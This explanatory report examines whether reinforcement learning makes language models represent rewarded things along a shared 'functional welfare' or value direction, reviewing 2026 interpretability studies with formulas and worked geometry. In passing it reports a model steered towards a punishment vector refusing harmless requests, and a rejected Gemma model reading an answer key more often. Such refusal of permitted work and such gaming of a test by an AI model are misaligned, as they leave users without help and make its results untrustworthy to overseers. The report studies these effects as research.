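# Do models represent what they were rewarded for as generic positive valence?

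## What it would mean for a reward to become a general sense of good

In reinforcement learning, a process outside a neural network assigns each of the network's actions or outputs a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make highly scored behaviour more likely. Language models commonly go through this training after pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. Its effects on a model's behaviour are fairly easy to see, but its effects inside the network are harder to establish. Several groups ran experiments in 2026 that bear on whether the network comes to represent the things that earned reward as good in a shared, general sense, or represents each one only as the particular thing to pursue.

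A language model can be trained to play a maze by text. At each turn it reads what lies to the north, east, south and west, and answers with one letter. If stepping on a ruler emoji earns a reward, the model learns to head for rulers, which had no special significance for it before training. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) built a maze of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, using emoji chosen for their lack of pleasant or unpleasant associations. Training could produce this behavior in two ways, and the model would play equally well either way. It may have connected rulers to something the model already used for good things in general, so that a ruler now shares something inside the network with a correct proof or a grateful user. Or it may have installed a disposition to step on rulers that is unrelated to anything else.

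### What the reward changes

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm, each scored action changes them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ stands for the weights, π(a|s) for the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, R for the reward and η for a small step size. Suppose the model answers "N", lands on a ruler and earns R = 1. The update nudges every weight in whichever direction makes "N" more probable in that situation. With R = −1 the nudges go the other way.

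The formula does not feed R to the network as an input. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin points out that the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it makes no difference to how the network processes that input. An exception is when the score appears in the text itself, as when a user types "+1", because the model can then react to it like any other text. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from the same mechanics that it is a mistake to think of reward as a trained network's goal. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that were active just before each press, and these mostly concern trash. It does not strengthen computations about the button, because none were active.

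That argument seems to favour the narrow reading of the ruler case, but Turner adds a footnote that gives a reason to doubt it. Updates probably come more easily along the lines of concepts a network already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can, after a bear frightens it, learn to run from large furry animals. A language model enters the maze with many concepts from human text, including success and failure, and the easiest way for it to learn about rulers might be through those. Turner says he had not yet analysed what pretraining changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the training updates only about 5 to 30 percent of a language model's parameters, but this is equally consistent with reusing old machinery and with learning a small new habit.

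Four terms need separating here, because the literature slides between them.

Reward is the number the model receives at each step, and value is the total reward it can expect from here on. Suppose reaching a ruler gives a reward of 1, stepping on a plain square gives −0.01, and three plain squares lie between the model and the ruler. The next step gives −0.01, but the value of the position is 0.97 if the model walks straight to the ruler. For language models on ordinary tasks, *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines value as the likelihood that the model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals. Only the feedback a model receives changes its weights. Part of the confusion about reward comes from textbook theory, where, as *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out, the reward function both describes that feedback and defines the best behaviour.

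A goal representation is internal activity that stands for a target and helps steer behaviour towards it. The clearest example comes from a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in one layer that track where the cheese is, each a grid of activity covering the maze. When they raised just one of that layer's 32,768 activations, the network often moved to the matching spot in the maze. This activity represents the cheese, and the experiment gives no evidence that it is linked to anything else.

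Valence, finally, is the good-or-bad aspect of a representation. Philosophers usually mean felt pleasantness or unpleasantness. This report uses the functional sense from *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a review of the evidence for valence in language models. In that sense, a state has valence if it plays the functional role of a pleasant or unpleasant state, whether or not anyone feels it. Williams gives a good example of how valence differs from value, which is that a cool-headed chess player can follow exactly how well the game is going without much pleasure or displeasure. The related phrase "functional welfare" is also ambiguous. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) find that it can mean a model's representation of how things are going relative to its goals or, more broadly, the outward behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in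 a being with moral status.

### How to look for a direction

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand, for each token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers, called activations, can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through this space along which some property varies. Researchers in the field generally work from the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts as directions and that distance along a direction gives the concept's intensity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are encoded this way, from a strong version, that all are. The weak version has good support, but the strong version is false for some models. It is therefore reasonable to look for a "good" direction, though a model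 may not have one.

The commonest way to get a direction is the difference-in-means vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the activation in case x, P is the set of cases that have the property, and N is the set that lacks it. Jiang and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and a user answers +1 or −1. They took the first paragraph written after the assistant had found the rule, averaged the model's activations over the tokens after the dash, subtracted the average over the tokens before it, and repeated this across conversations. The resulting vector should point from "not there yet" to "this is working". It will also capture any other difference between the two sets, such as position, since tokens after the dash come later in the paragraph.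 This interpretation therefore depends heavily on whether the vector behaves sensibly in quite different tasks.

A probe finds a direction by fitting weights that predict some quantity from a model's activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, used the choices to score each task, and fitted the formula w·x + b to predict the score from the activations x. The weights w are the direction. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also notes this limitation, which much of the public discussion omits.

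To learn about use, researchers have to interfere. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \hat v$$

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. Removal, or ablation, subtracts whatever component of h lies along v̂. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes both as interventional evidence, a rung above probing. They answer different questions, though. Steering shows that a push along the direction can move behaviour. Removal tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on it, and the two can disagree in the same model: Williams points out that Gilg and colleagues could control choices by adding their vector, yet removing it left the model's natural choices essentially unchanged.

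The logit lens is a quicker but less rigorous tool. A language model ends by converting its last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the lens applies that conversion to a direction or to an earlier layer. When applied to the value axis of Jiang and colleagues, it gives high scores to Chinese tokens meaning "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points". This result is suggestive but hard to weigh. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*, warned that it shows only part of what is happening in the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it fails altogether on some model families.

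### Good, or merely cold

A probe can predict which tasks a model picks without detecting a representation of goodness. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference with ice cream, which a mind may represent as cold (a descriptive property) or as good (an evaluative one). If a model happens to like mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict its choices very well. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post on the same line of work, gives the subtler example of a state that tracks "this action leads to food", which would correlate almost perfectly with an animal's valuations but still only describe the world.

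Changing what the model favours while holding the object fixed can distinguish a representation of value from one that only detects the object. If the model is told that it hates cheese, a cheese detector's response to cheese tasks will stay the same, while the response of a representation that evaluates those tasks should drop. Gilg and colleagues therefore require that an evaluative representation predict preferences across tasks and contexts, that its response to a task change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and that steering along it alter the model's choices.

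Butlin's conditions are more general. A state that represents something as good or bad should track how good or bad that thing is, which in practice means tracking some descriptive property that goes with its goodness or badness. The state should also motivate actions that amount to taking a stance on the thing: continuing or stopping an action, pursuing or avoiding a state, approaching or withdrawing from a stimulus. He contrasts this with a creature conditioned to turn left at a certain junction. Reaching the junction triggers the turn, but turning left doesn't amount to treating the junction as good or bad.

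The ruler doesn't fit clearly into either of these cases. Stepping on a ruler is a way of approaching it, which looks like a stance towards it, but four reflexes ("ruler to the north, answer N", and so on) would produce the same steps. Butlin tentatively adds a condition that helps distinguish the two, which is that the states in question serve as inputs to further cognition instead of causing actions directly. If the activity that a ruler evokes also influences whether the model treats a detour as worthwhile, reflexes become a less plausible explanation. Butlin also says that the output conditions need a fuller account, which seems right.

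Even a real evaluation could apply only to rulers. A generic one would have to represent the value of unlike things in a single format that the network uses to compare them. Economists and neuroscientists call this a common currency, and Carruthers, in *On Valence*, treats valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. Williams accepts a common currency as a marker of valence but warns that human brains probably use several value scales, some of them unconnected to pleasantness. He also cautions that consistent choices alone don't establish that a system has a common currency inside it, only that an observer can describe its choices as if one number lay behind them.

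### A shared part and a specific part

The question whether a rewarded thing is represented as "good" or as itself sounds like a choice between two answers. The geometry allows both at once. Write the difference-in-means vector for a task i as

$$d_i = c_i\, g + s_i, \qquad g \cdot s_i = 0$$

where g is a direction of length 1 that all the tasks share, c_i is the amount of it in task i, and s_i is what remains, specific to that task.

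Let task A be reaching rulers and task B getting sums right, in a toy space of three dimensions with g as the first coordinate. Put d_A = (3, 4, 0) and d_B = (3, 0, 4). Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the cosine between them, the usual measure of how far two directions agree, is

$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 4}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.36$$

Finding a shared direction does not show that the goal reduces to it. Suppose unrewarded cases sit at zero and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Rewarded cases score 3 and unrewarded ones 0, so a cut-off of 1.5 sorts every case in task A correctly and transfers perfectly to task B. But the task-specific part makes up 16 of the 25 units of squared length in each rewarded vector, or 64 percent. Erasing the shared coordinate leaves (0, 4, 0) for task A. If the part of the network that picks the next step uses the second coordinate, the model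 still walks to rulers as before.

Averaging across tasks makes the task-specific part easy to miss. If we average the vectors for n such tasks, each with its own specific coordinate, the mean has 3 in the shared coordinate and 4/n in each of the others. Its cosine with g is 0.73 for two tasks and 0.95 for sixteen. The mean of sixteen tasks therefore looks almost purely "good", although 64 percent of each task vector's squared length is still specific to that task.

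The percentages are shares of squared length and don't measure influence. A small component can produce the whole effect if later layers read it. Vectors with little overlap can also have the same effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites a finding by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner of more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induce the same behaviour. Real cosines can also be much lower than the one in the toy example. Williams reports a cosine of +0.12 between the maze axis of Han and colleagues and the main good-or-bad component among a model's emotion concepts. That is a little over one percent of the squared length, but the cosine is still much larger than the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a space of some 2,500 dimensions.

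The shared part may not be valence, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it is. Reaching a ruler and finishing a sum correctly have other things in common. For example, both are attempts that have just succeeded.

### Four views

Han and colleagues hold that reward training attaches new tasks to a good-or-bad direction the model already had. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest instead that the shared direction measures whether what the model is currently doing will succeed, whatever that is. A third view, which builds on the work of Gilg and colleagues, is that the model has one general measure of how much it favours each option, which depends on its current persona (the character it is playing). A fourth view, closest to the work of Turner and of Mini and colleagues, is that learned goals stay tied to their targets and anything they share is incidental to pursuing them.

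In their pure forms they lead to different expectations.

| View | Transfer to unrelated tasks | Steering along the shared direction | Removing the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing good-or-bad direction | Strong, even in the model before reward training | Shifts tone, confidence and willingness together | Weakens pursuit of the rewarded thing |
| Expected success | Strong for whether an attempt is working, weak for which option the model wants | Makes the model persist or backtrack, with the same target | Spoils the judgement of when to change course |
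| General preference | Strong for choices between unfamiliar options, and follows changes of preference | Changes which option the model picks | Makes choices close to indifferent |
| Target-specific goals | Weak, or confined to side effects | Leaves the destination alone | Leaves pursuit largely intact |

The first two views are the hardest to distinguish, because Han and colleagues describe their axis in terms of goals, as tracking whether things are going the model's way. The informative cases are those where success and liking diverge, such as when a model competently finishes a task it would never have picked.

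## The view that reward attaches new tasks to an existing good-or-bad direction

In *How's it going?*, the May version of their maze study, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) argue that a model learns to step on rulers by using an internal estimate it already had of how well or badly things are going for it, relative to its goals. They call the direction that carries this estimate the functional welfare axis. On this view, reward training links stepping on rulers to the end of the axis that a correct sum already activates, and stepping on a punished emoji to the other end.

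Earlier work had hinted at something similar. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. But insecure code has bad associations in human text, so those experiments can't separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of those associations. Han and colleagues chose neutral emoji to avoid this problem.

### Three emoji and two vectors

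Each square of the maze holds one of three emoji. A triangular ruler brings a reward, a card index brings a penalty, and a receipt brings a very small penalty. The authors call them Gold, Mold and Path, but the model never sees these words. In *functional-wellbeing*, a public replication of the study, davidafrica lists the values as +20, −10 and −0.1. A square turns into a card index after the model visits it, so the model can't go back the way it came.

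The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about four billion parameters. The training algorithm, Dr.GRPO, has the model play a group of runs and judges each run against the others. In the update formula, the reward R gives way to

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

which is the reward of run i minus the average for its group of n runs. A run that costs points can still count in a move's favour if the other runs went worse.

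After training, Han and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the token where it gives its move. They sorted the cases by the emoji that the move led to and took the average for each, written here as a with a subscript. The vectors for rewarded and punished moves are then

$$v_{\text{Gold}} = a_{\text{Gold}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{Mold}} + a_{\text{Path}}), \qquad v_{\text{Mold}} = a_{\text{Mold}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{Gold}} + a_{\text{Path}})$$

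At that token the model has read what lies on the neighbouring squares but has not yet moved. The vectors therefore describe a model that is about to get a good or bad outcome, not one that is reacting to a reward it has received. Control vectors computed the same way from the model before maze training contain whatever the emoji and the wording of the prompt contribute by themselves.

The most important check was to swap the rewarded and punished emoji. The results stay the same when the ruler is punished and the card index is rewarded, so a faint good association with rulers can't explain them. Rulers might still have such an association, and the post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* calls the maze only "(mostly)" neutral.

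The results also held across model sizes and families, across reinforcement learning algorithms, and with or without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Nor did they depend on using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. LoRA might force a model to reuse directions it already has, because it leaves little room to build new ones, but the effects remained when all the weights were trained.

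### What the vectors do outside the maze

Under the logit lens, the punishment vector promotes tokens related to failure and impossibility, and the reward vector does the opposite. Han and colleagues also compared both vectors with emotion vectors, directions extracted from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. After maze training, the reward vector lies on the side of pleasant emotions and the punishment vector on the side of unpleasant ones. The control vectors barely show this pattern. The overlap is small, though (cosine +0.12), so most of the maze axis must consist of something other than the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

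The authors then steered models with the vectors and looked at four kinds of behaviour:

- **Sentiment.** They asked a model about its own state and about the maze emoji, and had another language model rate the tone of its answers. The reward vector made the answers more positive and the punishment vector made them more negative.
- **Confidence.** After a factual question, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". The punishment vector lowered the probability of "True", and the reward vector raised it.
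- **Backtracking.** On mathematics problems, the punishment vector made the model interrupt sound reasoning with loops of doubt, such as "Actually, no — I think I made a typo. Wait — I don't know."
- **Refusal.** The punishment vector made the model turn down more requests, including harmless ones, and the reward vector made it more compliant.

A vector from a maze game moves all four together, which is striking but may have a mundane explanation. A vector that promotes words of failure and impossibility might directly make "False", "no" and "I can't" more likely. Answers would then sound more negative, confidence would drop and refusals would rise, without the model estimating anything about how it was doing.

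The tracking test is more informative here because it looks at when the axis becomes active, rather than what happens when someone pushes it. Han and colleagues found more activity towards the reward end when a model's answers were correct, both in mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also grouped the answers by the model's confidence and compared right with wrong answers within each group. If the axis tracked only confidence, the difference should nearly vanish within these groups. It didn't, so they conclude that the axis tracks more than confidence.

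Williams's result on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is harder to interpret because the experimenters measured the axis immediately after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". Any model that can understand this feedback could use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, however confident it was beforehand. The result still fits the view that the axis tracks an estimate of how things are going, since people also revise such estimates when corrected. It is much weaker evidence that the model can detect its own mistakes. Supporting the rival view, that the direction measures expected success, as Jiang and colleagues found for their value axis, would require measurements taken before the feedback.

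Refusals of harmless requests give some reason to think that the axis tracks more than progress, since a model could register that it got a sum wrong without turning down the next request. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* argues that the axis combines a record of whether the model is succeeding with a set of reactions that go well beyond what a failure warrants. For this reason, the post warns against simply pushing a failing model towards the reward end, which might calm the model only by stopping it from registering the failure. However, a model that expects to fail at everything might reasonably decline to try, so the refusals aren't conclusive.

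### Why "recruited" and not "created"

In the most important experiment for this view, Han and colleagues took the vectors from the maze-trained model and added them to the activations of the original model, which had never played the maze. Sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal all shifted as before.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations, and the model's later layers turn it into behaviour. If the punishment vector makes the untrained model express doubt and refuse, the model must already have been able to respond that way before maze training, so training can only have changed what triggers the response.

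The tracking results also support this view. In the untrained model, activity along the axis already differs between correct and incorrect answers, but not between steps onto rulers and steps onto card indexes. After training, it differs in both cases. The word *Recruits* in the title of the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, refers to this change.

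The effects also appear in models that have had only pretraining, so the axis can't have come from the later stage in which companies reward a model for helpful answers, where praise and correctness go together by design. Its most likely origin is human text, in which failure, doubt, giving up and low spirits often occur together. A follow-up by Abdullah and colleagues, which Jhaveri and colleagues describe, likewise found that the axis is present before any reinforcement learning. At that point it already accounts for a small but reliable share of the activity that the model can put into words, and reinforcement learning enlarges that share.

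However, a model can have such a direction without the direction affecting its choices. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite work by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo, a family of models whose intermediate training stages are public. The directions for good and bad hardly change from the pretrained model to the finished one. But when Berg and Kaiser added good or bad valence to the hidden activity of the 32-billion-parameter model, it had almost no effect on the pretrained version's choices. The effect emerged during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A pretrained model may therefore have a direction for describing good and bad situations that only later training connects to choice. If so, "recruited" accurately describes the representation, but part of its motivational role would be new.

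### How opposite are the two vectors?

Han and colleagues describe the reward and punishment vectors as nearly antiparallel, or pointing in almost opposite directions. We would expect this if good and bad were the two ends of a single line. davidafrica gives the cosine in the original study as −0.85, where −1 would be exactly opposite. However, the way Han and colleagues computed the vectors would make the cosine negative even if the model had no good-or-bad line.

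The reason is that each vector has half of the other group's average subtracted from it. To see the effect, measure everything from the neutral average, and write g for the step from neutral to rewarded and m for the step from neutral to punished. The definitions become

$$v_{\text{Gold}} = g - \tfrac{1}{2}m, \qquad v_{\text{Mold}} = m - \tfrac{1}{2}g$$

Now suppose that the model treats the three emoji merely as three different things, with each average at distance 1 from the other two. The averages form an equilateral triangle, the angle between g and m is 60 degrees, and g·m = 1/2. Then

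$$v_{\text{Gold}}\cdot v_{\text{Mold}} = \tfrac{5}{4}\,g\cdot m - \tfrac{1}{2}|g|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|m|^2 = \tfrac{5}{8} - 1 = -\tfrac{3}{8}$$

Each vector has squared length 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the cosine is (−3/8)/(3/4) = −0.5. Three arbitrary objects, none of them good or bad, would give the same cosine. If we subtract only the neutral average, the vectors are g and m themselves, and their cosine in the same triangle is +0.5.

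When g and m have equal length and a cosine of c between them, the cosine of the published kind of vector works out as

$$\cos(v_{\text{Gold}}, v_{\text{Mold}}) = \frac{5c - 4}{5 - 4c}$$

| Arrangement of the three averages | Subtracting the mean of the other two | Subtracting neutral only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral exactly halfway between rewarded and punished | −1 | −1 |
| Good and bad independent (at right angles from neutral) | −0.8 | 0 |
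| All three equally far apart | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The middle row is the most important because even completely independent good and bad directions would give −0.8, or about −0.86 if one were twice as long as the other. A cosine of −0.85 is therefore compatible with good and bad being independent. If the two directions have equal lengths, it corresponds to a cosine of only about −0.16 between g and m.

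The second analysis, which subtracts only the neutral average, is therefore stronger. This calculation doesn't push the two vectors apart, and unrelated objects would give a positive cosine. Andy Han, the lead author, says that the vectors still point in opposing directions in this analysis. He also describes the three averages as more of a triangle than a straight line, with the neutral one somewhere between the others. Since the vectors oppose each other, the angle at the neutral corner must be more than 90 degrees. So there is a real opposition between rewarded and punished moves, but something also sets neutral moves apart from both.

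The steering results have the same problem, so they are not fully independent evidence that the reward and punishment vectors are opposites. Subtracting the reward vector has much the same effect as adding the punishment vector, but this is partly because the reward vector is defined as g − m/2, so subtracting it adds half of m. Steering with g and m separately would be a fairer test.

In the replication, davidafrica obtained a cosine of −0.54 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen model and counts this as recruiting the axis, but it is barely past the same baseline for three unrelated emoji. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gives better evidence, because its cosine went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 once it had mastered the maze. The formula stayed the same throughout, so it can't be the source of the change. A Llama model that never mastered the maze ended at +0.09. These figures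 are averages over the late layers. In the early layers the cosine is strongly negative for every model. davidafrica attributes this to the emoji being different tokens, which is what the equilateral triangle would lead us to expect.

One commentator, Sandberg, asked whether the good and bad vectors could be made independent. As the table shows, independent vectors would have a cosine of zero when only the neutral average is subtracted. Independence might let a developer soften a model's overreaction to failure without also strengthening its response to success. The maze is a poor place to look for it, since every step towards a ruler is also a step not taken onto a card index. Training with only rewards in one environment and only penalties in another would give the vectors more chance to become independent. Adding both vectors to a model at once could then test whether they had, since opposite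 ends of a single line should cancel out, while independent directions should produce both sets of effects.

Some evidence suggests that a bad direction need not be the reverse of a good one. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared sentences about five kinds of painful situation with matched sentences about fear, anger, unpleasant events and neutral matters. It found a direction for pain in all 25 models examined, including models with only pretraining. This direction responds when someone in a conversation harms the model but not when a user is suffering, while the directions for fear and negative emotion show the opposite pattern. The words at the far end from pain include "calm" and "relaxed", but also "fear" and "concern", so that end does not simply represent things going well. Some of this separation comes from the method, which removed the main lines of variation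 among the comparison sentences, and these would include much of what unpleasant things have in common. The paper also extracted the direction from descriptions rather than from punished behaviour. Whether reward training could produce a bad direction that is not the reverse of a good one remains untested.

### How much of this comes from reward?

Han and colleagues found that most of the effects persist when they replace reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example moves and receives no reward. This is partly to be expected, because the supervised update is the simple reinforcement update with R set to 1 and the move taken from an example instead of chosen by the model. But the result weakens the idea that the maze isolates "pure reward". Rulers may become connected to the axis because the model learns which moves are right, whether or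 not it is rewarded for them. A model that has read a great deal about right and wrong answers could easily treat the move it has learned to make as a correct answer and the alternative as a mistake.

It is also unclear what the axis has become attached to. If training had made the model represent rulers themselves as good, it might speak well of them in other settings. Han asked the model about the emoji partly to test this, but the results were unclear and he left them out of the paper. He considers this a null result and doesn't think the model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though he adds that nobody has studied the question rigorously. This fits how the vectors were made, using moments when the model was about to step on something. The model may represent the move within the game as good, rather than the object. That representation would still be generic, but narrower than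 "rulers are good" implies.

It is also unknown whether the axis reflects the amount of reward. Han said he did not know whether the vectors track the total reward of a run, but he expected them to separate high-reward from low-reward runs. A general sense of good should come in degrees, so a ruler worth 20 should produce more activity than one worth 5. A model that only sorted moves into right and wrong would not show this difference.

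Han also allows that the welfare axis may be only one part of what reward changes. The tests outside the maze can detect only the shared part of the vectors, so a part specific to rulers could still drive most of the model's behavior in the maze. Removing the axis from a trained model and watching it play would help show whether its pursuit of rulers depends on the axis.

Another weakness is that the broad effects come from steering, which can push activity well beyond its usual range. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that naturally occurring states are weaker than steered ones. They also tried to produce such a state without steering, by repeatedly rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model expressed more frustration, and its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. An ordinary setback can evidently change several behaviours together. But the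 experiment used a different model and no maze, so it can't show that reward training attaches new tasks to whatever state was responsible.

Williams doubts that the axis works as a common currency for decisions, although the study compares it to one. A brain might use a sense of reward to update what an animal does next time, but maze training does not need such an internal signal to change the model's weights. The study also did not find separate values for the four possible moves, which the model would need to compare them on a single scale. The backtracking results are still consistent with a simpler role, in which the axis only influences whether the model carries on or tries something else.

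He proposes an experiment that could undermine the view. The experimenter would let a model that has never seen the maze explore it without rewards or verbal feedback. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model along the axis by an amount that matches the missing reward: strongly positive for a ruler, strongly negative for a card index, and slightly negative for a receipt. The experimenter would then stop steering and check whether the model now prefers rulers and, if it does, whether reversing the signs reverses the preference. A model that learned this way would be using the axis as a reward signal within a single conversation, without changes to its weights. If it learned nothing, the axis could still reflect how things are going, but it would be harder to maintain that the model uses it to learn what to pursue.

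## The view that the shared direction measures expected success

A model could respond to rulers, correct sums and satisfied users in the same way without representing any of them as good. It would only need an internal estimate of whether what it is doing will work. The estimate would rise when the model stepped towards a ruler in the maze or wrote a sound line of algebra in a proof. When the estimate fell, the model would check its work, change its approach or give up, and an observer could easily mistake this for something like distress.

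The maze study is compatible with this view. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* defines functional welfare as an estimate of the model's success in pursuing its goals. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues call value, the chance that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. Williams notes the resemblance and argues that such an estimate isn't valence, even in the functional sense. People often feel more anxious as they get closer to a goal, and a sudden pain or an unexpected pleasant smell can feel bad or good even when it has little to do with any goal. If the direction measures expected success, reward training does use something generic, but not a general sense of good.

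### A game with a hidden rule

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis without training any model. They used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites Wikipedia paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and a user scores each attempt +1 or −1. Each conversation covered three to eight paragraphs, with up to five attempts at each. Of the 50 rules, 15 concerned form, such as including a semicolon, and 35 concerned content, such as mentioning a gemstone.

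The model under study, Qwen3-8B, did not play the game itself, because real play was too noisy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part instead. It followed wrong guesses until a randomly chosen paragraph, then found the rule and satisfied it at the first attempt from then on. The researchers recorded Qwen's activations on the finished conversations and computed a difference-in-means vector for each layer ℓ:

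$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T^c_{\text{post}}|}\sum_{t \in T^c_{\text{post}}} h_t^{(\ell)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T^c_{\text{pre}}|}\sum_{t \in T^c_{\text{pre}}} h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here C is the set of conversations and h is the activation at token t. Both sets of tokens come from the first paragraph after the player has found the rule: T_pre holds those before the token that satisfies it (the dash, say), and T_post those after. To score a new stretch of text s, the researchers averaged the cosine between the axis and each token's activation:

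$$\text{val}^{(\ell)}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\cos\left(h_t^{(\ell)}, v^{(\ell)}\right)$$

They tested the axis on 25 rules that weren't used to build it. In layers 21 and 22, it separated the tokens after the dash (or its equivalent) from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The axis is therefore not tied to dashes or gemstones. But this test can't rule out that the axis tracks position, because the second group of tokens also comes later in the new paragraphs.

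Another possibility is that the axis tracks whether a requirement has been met, which is not quite the same as whether a strategy will succeed. The player has already worked out the rule and stated it in its reasoning before it starts the paragraph, so its chance of success should be high from the first word. All that changes at the dash is that the paragraph now meets the requirement. The logit lens doesn't settle this. Some of the tokens the axis promotes are encouraging, but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission", and others near the top include "wording" and "again".

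### Mathematics and code

The case that the axis measures expected success depends on how it behaves outside the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Activity along the axis was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. Over the last ten tokens before the reply, the axis already separated the questions on which the model would mostly express confidence from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. This result compares the axis with the model's stated belief, not with whether the answer was right.

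Activity on the axis also falls before the model changes its mind. Of 4,550 attempts at the questions, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Average activity was lower in these attempts and fell sharply just before the phrase. Williams suggests that the maze axis might represent how much better it is to persist than to switch, and that the model switches once this quantity crosses a threshold. If the value axis had the same role, we would expect its activity to fall just before "Wait".

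The results on code are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with versions damaged in four ways. They measured the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Cohen's d was 1.05 for programs with shuffled lines and 0.69 for programs with variable names replaced by single letters. Separation was weaker for logical bugs and syntax errors, which they attribute to how closely the damaged code resembles the original.

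However, renaming variables should not stop a program from working, so an estimate of whether the code will succeed should fall more for a real bug than for an ugly name. Instead, the value on the axis fell more for ugly names. Perhaps unreadable code makes later mistakes more likely, and the model has learned this. But the axis may also respond to how familiar or orderly the text looks.

Steering gives stronger evidence. When the researchers pushed activity towards high value, Qwen more often said that a half-finished AIME solution would turn out correct, and it backtracked less. Pushing the other way had the opposite effects. When they reversed the question, the answers again reversed, whereas a vector that simply made "yes" more likely would have raised the "yes" rate for both questions. On programming problems, high-value steering produced fewer lines, comments and type hints (optional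 notes about what kind of data a variable holds), while low-value steering produced long programs with rambling comments. The effects were similar in several of the later layers.

### Training a model to prefer a word

In all these cases, the prompt states the goal or at least makes it obvious. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training could change what the axis responds to. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO has no separate reward, though the choice between the answers plays a similar role. Each of 50 copies of Qwen3-8B learned to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five.

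After training, the models picked their word from new lists 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. To measure the internal change, the researchers put each option in turn into the assistant's answer and compared activity along the axis on that word. The trained word ranked highest in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent before training, and the rate rose in 44 of the 50 models. The researchers also trained ten more models to avoid a word, and that word then ranked lowest in 27.3 percent of trials, up from 21.9 percent.

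The change is consistent, but it is small beside the change in behaviour. If a model picks its word in 88 percent of trials and the axis ranks that word highest in only 36.2 percent, then in at least

$$88 - 36.2 = 51.8$$

percent of trials the model picks the word even though another one ranks higher on the axis. So the models can't be making most of their choices by taking whichever word has the highest value.

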